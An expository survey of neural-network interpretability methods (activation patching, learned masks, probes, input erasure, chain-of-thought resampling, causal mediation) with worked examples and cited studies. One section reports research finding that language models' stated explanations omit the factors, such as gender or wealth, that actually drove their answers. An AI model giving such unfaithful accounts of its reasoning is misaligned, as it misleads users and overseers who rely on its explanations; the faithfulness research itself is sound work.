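# Counterfactual interventions, learned neuron masks and probing: three families of methods for interpreting neural networks

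## The three families and the question each one asks

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the data. Reading these numbers explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that one could in principle write down a complete mathematical description of a language model and still have no explanation of why it behaves as it does in a particular case.

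Researchers have therefore developed more indirect methods, many of which belong to three families. In a counterfactual intervention, a researcher changes something in the input or inside the network and measures how the output changes. With a learned mask, the researcher looks for a small set of parts that can do a task without the rest. A probe is a small separate model that uses the numbers inside the network to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject. Researchers can apply all three to the same network, which makes it easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another.

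### From neurons to next-word probabilities

A neuron, or unit, is one number-producing element of a network. It takes in numbers from earlier elements, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple function *f*, for instance one that turns negative values into zero:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result *a* is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights and bias are fixed, but the activation depends on the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each of which works on the output of earlier ones, and the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, a vector *h*.

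Researchers use the word "neuron" in somewhat different ways. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, apply it to the units of ordinary layers and to elements of the feature maps in image networks. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, count every coordinate of a layer's output vector as a neuron. This broad usage suits language models, where many of the vectors researchers study are sums of several components' outputs.

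A frozen network is a trained network whose weights the researcher does not change. Training a mask or a probe changes only the mask or the probe. If it also changed the network's weights, the researcher would be explaining a different network from the one they started with.

Most current language models are transformers, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set out the standard design. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table. The vectors then go through a stack of layers with two blocks each. The attention block, which consists of several "heads" working in parallel, moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling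 steps, one layer does this:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and the blocks' contributions, and it makes sense to ask what one block contributed. The model then converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

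Given the input "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so a model that relied on it would favour "is". To predict "are" correctly, the model has to move information about "keys" from the second word to the last position.

### One sentence, three questions

A researcher who intervenes asks how the output would have changed if something had been different. The simplest way to find out is to replace "keys" with "key" in the input, run the model again, and see how far the probability of "are" drops. This shows that the word matters, but not where in the network. To find out where, the researcher can use activation patching, which means saving one activation from the run on "The key to the cabinet" and then running the model on the plural sentence with the saved value in place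 of the same activation.

Mueller and colleagues trace the reasoning to the philosopher David Lewis, for whom an event E depends causally on C if E would occur given C and would not occur without it. For networks they use a graded measure, the indirect effect:

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

Here *x* is the input and *m* is whatever the researcher measures, such as the probability of "are". *V* is the part under study, *v* is its normal value and *v′* is the replacement. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter has set directly. For example, if the probability of "are" is 0.6 in the ordinary run and 0.2 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.4. Researchers can also replace *v* with zero or an average over many inputs, which they call ablation. The choice can change which parts look important, because the indirect effect is always relative to *v′*.

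Patching one neuron at a time says nothing certain about neurons that only matter together, and trying every combination is hopeless. A single layer of 768 neurons has more than 10²³¹ subsets. A learned mask is a way around this, and it comes with a different question: which parts are enough for the task? The researcher attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each neuron, multiplies the neuron's activation by it, and lets an optimisation procedure settle the numbers. The Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on auxiliary models, course material from David Bau's research group, gives the objective in its simplest form:

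loss = task loss + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The task loss stays low as long as the model still ranks "are" above "is" across a large collection of sentences like this one. The other term adds a penalty λ for every neuron the mask keeps. If forty neurons survive, those forty are enough for agreement on these sentences with everything else switched off. A different forty might have worked as well, and the mask does not show what any of them represents.

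With a probe, the question is which concepts one can read from the activations. The researcher collects many sentences, labels each subject as singular or plural, runs the frozen network on them, and saves the vector at the last word before the verb, here "cabinet". The word itself is the same in "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", but its vector need not be. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, write the activation as z(n, w), for neuron *n* at word *w*, and stress that the same word can produce different values in different contexts. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the vector. In the linear case it is just

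ŷ = Wh + b

where *W* and *b* are the classifier's own weights and bias. If it also gets new sentences right, the number of the subject is there to be read at that layer.

A classifier trained only on sentences like "The dog is" and "The dogs are", where the subject is always the nearest noun to the verb, might learn the number of the nearest noun rather than the number of the subject. Phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" can distinguish the two, because the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. Probing doesn't involve the model's own choice between "are" and "is", so a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

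The three methods could give different answers when two neurons both encode that "keys" is plural and either would be enough by itself. Patching one of them changes little, because the other is still in place. A learned mask with a penalty for each neuron it keeps will tend to keep one and drop the other. A probe could read the plural from either. None of these results is wrong, but a researcher who had only the patching result might well conclude that neither neuron is involved in agreement.

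### Other ways of dividing the field

These three families are one of several ways to divide the methods. Millière and Buckner also name three main approaches, but theirs are probing, attribution and causal intervention, with no separate category for learned masks. Attribution methods score each part of the input for its influence on a particular prediction. The boundary between attribution and intervention is not very firm. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which uses four categories, counts removing input words as attribution, though this is plainly an intervention by the definition above.

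A coarser classification separates methods that observe a network from methods that intervene on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, classes probing as observational. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) divide methods into four groups: representation visualization (which includes probes), representation disentanglement, causal intervention, and circuit tracking, the search for pathways through the network. Their groups also roughly follow the order of work, since observation supplies hypotheses about which parts matter and intervention then tests them. Zhang and colleagues instead sort methods by purpose, with six kinds for locating the parts behind a behaviour and three for steering the model. Replacing an activation can serve either purpose, depending on whether the aim is to learn something or to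 get a different output.

Räuker and colleagues classify methods by the part of the network they help to explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations (the vectors inside the network). They then divide them by whether they are applied during or after training. This separates the three families, with masks over weights placed under weights, ablation under neurons, and probing under latent representations. The arrangement is probably right for an engineer who wants to repair a particular part. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a result proves, because the heading for neurons covers both ablation and searches for the inputs that excite a neuron most, and only ablation tests what the neuron does to the output.

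Mueller and colleagues classify methods by their unit of analysis and by how they search for it. The units range from whole layers through neurons and attention heads to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Researchers can test every neuron in turn, but there are infinitely many directions, so finding one takes optimisation. Mueller and colleagues class both probes and learned masks as supervised searches because both need labelled data. Fan and colleagues cover only methods that rank neurons by their relevance to a concept. Some of these methods train a classifier and use its weights for the ranking. Others, called "corpus-based" methods, use statistics directly, for example by subtracting a neuron's average activation on all other words from its average on words that belong to the concept. Both kinds address the probing question, although the corpus-based methods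 don't train a probe.

The Bau Lab course has the classification closest to the three families. It separates direct intervention from two kinds of auxiliary model, probes and masks, for practical reasons. Interventions need many runs and some prior idea of what to look for, whereas an auxiliary model can reveal patterns that nobody expected. The course also calls the evidence from learned masks correlational and advises students to check it by ablation. By contrast, Räuker and colleagues hold that the weights a mask picks out can be understood causally as specialising in the task.

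Learned masks seem to be more than correlational, because mask training repeatedly intervenes on the network by multiplying activations by zero and measuring the output. But the optimiser can select any subset of neurons that produces the right answers, with no guarantee that the subset has the same function in the intact network. This is a good reason to treat masks as a separate family.

Two other popular methods, gradient attribution and sparse autoencoders, are related to these families. Gradient attribution approximates an intervention with less computation. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to an activation by the change a researcher would have made to that activation, and the estimate is accurate to the extent that the network is roughly linear over that range. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time.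 It is closer to a probe, but it is trained without labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents.

### What "hypernetwork" means

Writing about learned masks sometimes uses the word "hypernetwork", which has a strict sense and a loose one. In the strict sense, which goes back to *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016), a hypernetwork is a network that generates the weights of another network. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) keeps this definition. The hypernetwork takes an input, such as a description of the task, and outputs weights. The main network runs with those weights, and its error is used to train the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork may now output a small add-on module or offsets to existing weights instead of a full set of weights.

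*HyperMask* (2023) uses a hypernetwork to produce a mask for each task and multiplies the main network's weights by that mask. However, its aim is to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and it trains the main network alongside the hypernetwork instead of freezing it.

Most learned masks are trained without a second network to produce them. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) attach one trainable number to each weight of a frozen network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, does the same with one number for each node and applies the resulting mask to every prompt and token.

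De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, train a second, shallow network that takes the main model's hidden states (its layer vectors) and outputs a mask over the input words. For "The keys to the cabinet" it might keep "keys" and drop "to", and it would produce a new mask for the next sentence. "Mask predictor" is a more exact name for this network than "hypernetwork", since it doesn't output weights. Each mask it produces describes a single input, whereas a mask of plain numbers describes a task as a whole. Because the predictor has its own weights, an odd-looking mask may reflect the predictor rather than the network under study.

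## Experiments that remove or replace parts of the input

The input is the easiest place to intervene on a network because a researcher only has to send in text and read the output, without access to weights or activations. The same experiment therefore works on a small sentiment classifier and on a commercial chatbot. The hard part is deciding what should replace the removed text, because the network always has to process some input.

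### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest measure defines the importance of a word as the model's score on the full input minus its score with the word removed:

importance(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here *x* is the input, *xᵢ* is its i-th word, and *f(y | x)* is the probability the model gives to a label *y*, usually the label it predicted for the full input. Suppose a sentiment classifier produces the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

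| Input | Probability of "negative" | Importance of the missing word |
|---|---|---|
| the film was not good | 0.90 | |
| the film was good | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| the was not good | 0.88 | 0.02 |

This classifier depends heavily on "not" and barely on "film". The leave-one-out method scores every word this way by removing each in turn, which takes one extra run per word. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) avoided most of these runs by estimating all the scores at once from the gradient, and found that the estimate picked the same words for removal as the full procedure.

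Leave-one-out underestimates the importance of redundant words. For example, again with invented numbers, a model gives "a dull and boring film" 0.97 for "negative". Deleting either "dull" or "boring" lowers this to 0.96, so each word scores only 0.01, but deleting both lowers it to 0.50, a drop of 0.47. This problem is called saturation. Either word alone provides enough evidence for the prediction, so deleting the other has little effect.

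Testing pairs of words would catch this case but would miss three redundant words. As with neurons, testing every subset soon becomes impossible, because a text of *n* words has 2ⁿ subsets. A five-word sentence has 32, a twenty-word sentence has over a million, and a 120-word review has about 10³⁶. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, could search exhaustively only on short texts, typically of ten tokens or fewer.

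A search over subsets also needs a definition of the best subset. Two common criteria are sufficiency, which is how confident the model stays when it sees only the few words in the subset, and comprehensiveness, which is how much its confidence falls when those words are removed. In the example, "dull" might be sufficient alone, but a comprehensive set has to include "boring" too. Hase and colleagues compared search methods on six text classification datasets, typically allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Only their own method, which makes small random changes to ten candidate subsets in parallel and keeps the improvements, consistently did better than trying random subsets. LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the effects of many random deletions, did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

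Much of the literature on explaining predictions consists of variations on this experiment. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) fits 26 existing methods, including the popular LIME and SHAP, into one framework. In this framework, the methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence.

### Two early experiments

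Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied erasure to several kinds of network and at several levels, from single numbers in a word's vector to whole phrases. To test words, they used sentences from film reviews, labelled from very negative to very positive, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when they erased a word. They compared a plain recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, with an LSTM, which has gates controlling what it carries forward, and with an LSTM that reads in both directions. "Wonderful" scored 0.7 in the plain network, 3.3 in the LSTM and 9.5 in the two-way LSTM, which was also the most accurate of the three. Li and colleagues conclude that the gates help a network focus on sentiment words. This is plausible, but the relative change is also larger when the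 model was already confident, so the scores are not strictly comparable between networks.

Some words had negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. One positive review contained the phrase "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", and the bidirectional LSTM did better without "skip". Li and colleagues used such cases to find patterns in the model's mistakes, such as errors on sentiment words that describe a film's plot rather than its quality.

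Their results on word vectors illustrate redundancy. In one popular set of vectors, one of the fifty numbers per word dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the network, a different number became dominant. When they removed that one too and retrained again, performance was no worse. A high erasure score therefore shows what a particular trained network depends on, which can be much more than the task requires.

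Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes a model's decision. Their models rated hotels on service, location, rooms and value from TripAdvisor reviews averaging 120 words, far too long for an exhaustive search. So they used reinforcement learning to train a second network that decided whether to keep each word. It received a reward of 1/|D| if deleting the set *D* changed the rating, and zero otherwise. A further term discouraged scattered deletions. In the sample reviews they print, the deleted phrases mostly concern the aspect being rated. The two-way LSTM needed more deletions than a model with an attention mechanism, and some of them concerned other aspects. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the attention model is better, but their search only approximates the smallest set and could have worked less well on one model than on the other.

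Feng and colleagues removed the least important word instead of the important ones, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One would expect this procedure, which they called input reduction, to leave the words that matter most. They tried it on answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI).

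The reduced inputs were mostly nonsense. One paragraph in SQuAD describes how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's money for experiments in Colorado Springs. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. With a search that tried several orders of removal, the reduced inputs averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. Feng and colleagues then gave 200 examples per task to crowd workers. The workers' score fell from 81 with the original questions to 32 with the reduced ones on SQuAD, and from 76 to 41 on VQA. The workers also had little preference between the reduced inputs and inputs cut to the same length at random.

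Importance scores also changed a great deal as words were removed. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of a single supposedly unimportant word. A leave-one-out score is valid for the sentence it was computed on and may not hold after even a small edit.

Feng and colleagues attribute this behavior to overconfidence, because nobody had trained the models to be uncertain about fragments. The Tesla example therefore doesn't show that the model answers the question by reading only "did". When they fine-tuned the models to spread their probability more evenly on reduced inputs, the average reduced question on SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. On each of the other two tasks, the average grew by less than one word.

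### The objection that shortened inputs are unnatural

Networks are trained on whole sentences and whole images, so a sentence with a word removed is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The network's output may change more because the input is strange than because the word is missing. In an example from *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020), a classifier was 0.979 sure that "It's also, clearly, great fun" is positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding symbol lowered this to 0.890, so by the definition above the comma has an importance of 0.089. It seems unlikely that the comma contributes that much to the sentiment.

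In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels clearly held most of the information the task needs, so the original network's accuracy fell largely because the altered images were unfamiliar to it.

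Hooker and colleagues propose retraining as the standard test of an importance score. They remove the supposedly important pixels from the training and test images, train the network again, and measure how far accuracy falls. Several widely used scores did no better on this test than choosing pixels at random. However, the retrained network is a different network and can learn to rely on evidence that the original did not use. Retraining also does not solve the problem of saturation. If several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

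Hase and colleagues reject part of this reasoning. They point out that there is no doubt about why a particular trained network's confidence fell, since some words were replaced and this network reacts to the replacement in this way. Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but a model has learned nothing about kinds of input it never saw, and its reaction to them depends on accidents such as its random initial weights. For example, if a model is trained to classify single words and the word is deleted by replacing it with a mask symbol, every importance score depends on the model's output for a symbol it never saw in training on this task.

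Their remedy is to train the model on shortened inputs from the start. They doubled each training batch by adding copies that keep only 5 to 50% of the words and have the same labels. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over the six datasets and made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on shortened inputs. It also made explanations look worse. On SNLI, random search could find small subsets of words that made an ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. With the specially trained models, the best subsets it found lowered confidence by about 15 points on average. Some of the subsets that had seemed sufficient probably seemed so because the ordinary model behaves oddly on fragments, as with "did" in the Tesla question. The method requires training the model, so it doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

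Kim and colleagues leave the model alone and change the filler. They ask BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, for all the words that could plausibly stand in the gap, and average the classifier's output over them:

p(y | x without xᵢ) = Σ p(y | x with w in place of xᵢ) · p(w | rest of x)

The sum is over candidate words *w*, each weighted by the probability BERT assigns to it. Replacing the comma in the example with "a" leaves the classifier's output at 0.977, while "not" lowers it to 0.457 but gets much less weight. Over 500 sentences, this method gave words that human annotators had marked as neutral an average importance of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for blanking.

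Hase and colleagues compared averaging with four other ways of removing words. Accuracy under averaging was regularly more than ten points lower than under the best method, while hiding words from the attention mechanism or using BERT's own mask symbol did the least damage. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues removed between 20 and 80% of the words at once, which leaves BERT little context to guess from, whereas Kim and colleagues mostly removed one word at a time. Accuracy is also a doubtful measure of how unnatural an input is when the filler can change the meaning, since a classifier that changes its answer because the filler added "not" is working properly.

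Searching for a subset of the input that preserves the answer also risks hindsight bias, because the search can find words that are enough to produce the answer even though the model did not rely on them. De Cao and colleagues designed their mask predictor, DiffMask, to avoid this problem.

### Replacing instead of deleting

A third reply to the objection is to replace the word with another that makes an equally natural sentence. Two inputs that differ in only one property are called a minimal pair. The "key" and "keys" sentences are one such pair. Another is "the film was not good" and "the film was very good", which differ in whether they deny that the film is good.

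Replacement often isolates a cause better than deletion because deletion changes several things at once. Deleting "film" from "the film was not good" removes the word's meaning, breaks the grammar and shortens the sentence. If the output changes, any of these could be the cause. Replacing "film" with "book" keeps the grammar and length the same, so a change in the output must come from the difference between "film" and "book".

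It also makes the comparison explicit. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, borrow from social science the idea that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?". They illustrate it with a model that reads a biography and predicts that the person is a dentist. A mention of a medical centre helps to explain why the answer isn't "accountant", but it is no reason to prefer "dentist" to "surgeon". To measure this they consider only the probabilities of the two labels in question:

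effect = p(P) / (p(P) + p(Q)) before the intervention − the same ratio after it

Most of the experiments on words replace them with a mask symbol, using models trained with that symbol. Where human-edited versions of a text exist, the experiments use those instead, as in a study of negation in SNLI-type tasks. In that study, negation words mattered more for choosing "contradiction" over "follows" (an effect of 0.195) than for choosing it over "neither" (0.051), a difference that a single importance score would not show.

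Replacement has drawbacks too. The result depends on the substitute, as it does with activations. Replacing "good" with "great", for example, would suggest that the word hardly matters. An edit can also introduce unintended changes. For some questions, deletion is the better experiment, as the next study shows.

### Testing the reasons a language model gives

Editing the prompt is a direct way to check a chatbot's explanation of its answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. The model's explanations cited skills, traits and age in both versions, but never gender.

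Matton and colleagues turned this into a general procedure. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the KL divergence between the tested model's answers before and after the edit. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. Matton and colleagues also count how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between these counts and the effects. It is 1 if the model cites concepts in proportion to their effects.

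They scored three models on 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 50 responses per question:

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

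The oldest model ranks first in both columns, but the intervals overlap too much for the ranking to mean much. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the low-income man asks for help with the measurements. The models had to say who is generally incompetent, and all three almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. When Matton and colleagues removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models frequently picked the man asking for help. When they swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now rich.

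Deleting the mention of social status showed that it made the GPT models more cautious, presumably because of their safety training. Replacing the status showed that GPT-3.5 also treated rich and poor differently. Both GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity but not the men's wealth, which had the largest effect of any concept on GPT-4o's answers.

Matton and colleagues only deleted concepts from the medical questions, because it is hard to say how a slightly different test result should change the answer. In a case about a patient who had collapsed, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect of all concepts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32). Claude never cited it, but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The procedure depends on GPT-4o making clean edits, which it didn't always do, and it can fail when two concepts are correlated.

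These tests use questions that researchers chose in advance, whereas Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for odd behaviour in ordinary use. They run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each. An investigating agent, typically Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected and tests possible causes with 5 to 15 edits of the prompt, at a cost of one or two dollars per investigation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function *randomNum(max, min)*. In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the two parameters *a* and *b*, which doesn't change what the code does, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the model had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

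In another case, the model kept turning a comic story into one of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Replacing the phrase with "I love being accepted" kept the story a comedy. This substitution narrows the cause to the word "hooked", whereas deleting the phrase would have shown only that the phrase mattered.

Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured effects of the edits as established, but not the agent's explanation of them, since a convincing explanation can still miss important causes. They also used the edits to test three tools that describe a model's activations in words or as lists of features. An agent had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the feature the edit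 would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked the two as cause and effect.

### Editing a model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so researchers can run the same experiments on the reasoning. Deleting a sentence is a weak test, though, because the model may soon write it again. One alternative is to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer immediately, but this can miss the importance of an early sentence. If a late step is essential for the right answer, the forced answers will be wrong at every point before it, even if an early sentence had already made that step certain to come.

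Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model write its own replacement. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence *S*, have the model continue from there 100 times, and record the final answers. They do the same with *S* left in place. Some of the new continuations begin with a sentence that says much the same as *S*, which is no test of *S* at all, so they keep only those that begin with a sentence *T* of different meaning:

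importance(S) = KL( answers when a different T replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )

They applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. When they forced immediate answers, sentences that carry out calculations appeared most important. With the resampling method, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt and backtrack had more influence than calculations or recalled facts. A calculation may change the answer the model would give if forced to answer at that point, but an earlier decision had often already made the calculation inevitable.

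In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, from five digits at four bits each. This is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct final answer falls steadily between sentences 6 and 12. It rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces the plan to convert the number to decimal first. The model eventually reaches the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

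Saturation remains a problem with resampling. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that several routes may lead to the same later sentence, in which case a sentence on any one route will seem dispensable. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses removal instead, arguing that replacing many steps at once introduces new influences from the replacement text. This argument is reasonable for experiments on many steps together, but it applies less to Bogdan and colleagues, who replace one sentence at a time with text the model might have written anyway.

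In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) use a closely related measure. They sample 50 continuations from just before a step and 50 from just after it, and use them to estimate how much the step changes the chance that the model reaches its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps raised the possibility of a mistake in very similar words. One made no difference, but the other led to a sign error and increased the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Across their mathematics problems, only a minority of steps made a clear difference. Expressions of doubt were again among the most influential steps in correct solutions. In the small model they tested with extended reasoning switched on, calculations were too, although Bogdan and colleagues had found them less important.

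Du and colleagues also found that with extended reasoning, the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model has effectively solved these problems before it starts writing. This seems too strong, because each continuation from the first step still contains all the reasoning that follows. A high chance of success could also mean that the model can reach the answer by many routes, so no single step is essential.

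Stopping a model's reasoning early gives better evidence that some of it is superfluous. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the answer at the end of each step and found that it often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Cutting the reasoning off at that point shortened it by up to 55% with hardly any loss of performance, so for those problems, at least, the model did not need the later steps to give its answer.

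Identifying the influential steps from the text alone is much harder. When Du and colleagues asked language models to do this, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but remained far below the best score that measurement noise would allow. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but not on correct ones.

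## Experiments that replace values inside the network

Researchers apply the same logic to activations to find which parts of the network carry a word's influence to the output. They overwrite one activation partway through a run and recompute everything after it. This requires access to the network's internals, so most of the experiments below use models with public weights.

Activation patching takes three runs. Suppose the original input is "The keys to the cabinet", the altered input is "The key to the cabinet", and the measure is the score of "are" minus the score of "is", before the softmax. With invented numbers:

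1. The researcher runs the original input. The gap between the scores is 2.
2. The researcher runs the altered input and saves its activations. The gap is −1, so the model now prefers "is".
3. The researcher runs the original input again, but overwrites the output of one attention head at the last position with its saved value from step 2. The later layers recompute from there, and the gap comes out at 0.5.

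Changing the word moved the gap by 3, and replacing this one head's output moved it by 1.5:

(2 − 0.5) / (2 − (−1)) = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5

The head accounts for half of the change. The shares of different heads don't have to add up to one. If an early head passes information to a later head, and the output depends only on the later one, then patching either one produces the whole change. A head that moves the output away from the right answer has a negative share.

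### Zero, the average, or a value from another input

The result depends on the baseline, the value that replaces the original. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 after plural subjects and 2 after singular ones. On a plural sentence, zero ablation changes it by 6, mean ablation over an even mix of singular and plural sentences changes it by 2, and patching from a singular sentence changes it by 4. If the later layers respond in proportion, the neuron looks three times as important under zero ablation as under mean ablation.

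Zero ablation assumes that zero stands for the absence of information. That is false for this neuron, because the later layers never normally receive a zero from it. In *The Hittite problem*, a blog post on interpretability methods, Arora points out that a network might encode "no information" as a nonzero vector. Mueller (2024) makes an exception in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* for units that are normally zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

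Mean ablation removes whatever varies across a set of inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs matters. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which helps the model find the answer.

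Even a well-chosen average can be a value that the network never produces. Mueller repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, but their average is the circle's centre.

Activation patching avoids this because the new value comes from a real run. But it assumes that the two inputs differ only in the property of interest, and it can only detect parts whose values differ between them. For example, a head that signals that a verb comes next might have the same output for "key" and "keys", so patching it would change nothing, even though the model may need it to produce any verb. Mueller and colleagues therefore describe patching as precise but likely to miss parts that the task needs, and ablation as the reverse. Patching can still create unnatural states, since the patched head has its value for a singular subject while the rest of the network has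 values for a plural one.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the original input into the altered one, to see whether a part can restore the original answer. Cirillo and colleagues took the output of an audio classifier's first feed-forward block on a recording of a vacuum cleaner and inserted it into a run on a recording of rain. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classifier changed its answer. The same happened when they patched only the second block or only the third. Each block was enough to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the network needs any particular one of them to recognise a vacuum cleaner.

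### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for separating a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. For example, a drug may act on an illness directly, but it may also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the illness too. The aspirin is then the mediator. In a neural network, a change to the input corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head can be the mediator.

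The indirect effect, which activation patching measures, is the influence that passes through the mediator. The direct effect bypasses the mediator, and the total effect covers every route. Write *x* for the original input, *x′* for the altered one, *V* for the part under study and *m* for the measure:

total effect = m(x) − m(x′)

direct effect = m(x) − m(x′, with V held at its value on x)

In the example above, the total effect is 3 and the head's indirect effect is 1.5. To find the direct effect, the researcher changes the word but keeps the head's output at its original value. If the network only added up contributions, the direct effect would be the remaining 1.5. Real networks are not linear, so the direct and indirect effects can add up to more or less than the total.

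This analysis works better on a network than on a patient, because a researcher can run the same sentence through the network as often as necessary, with any combination of changes. Nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared both with the drug and without it.

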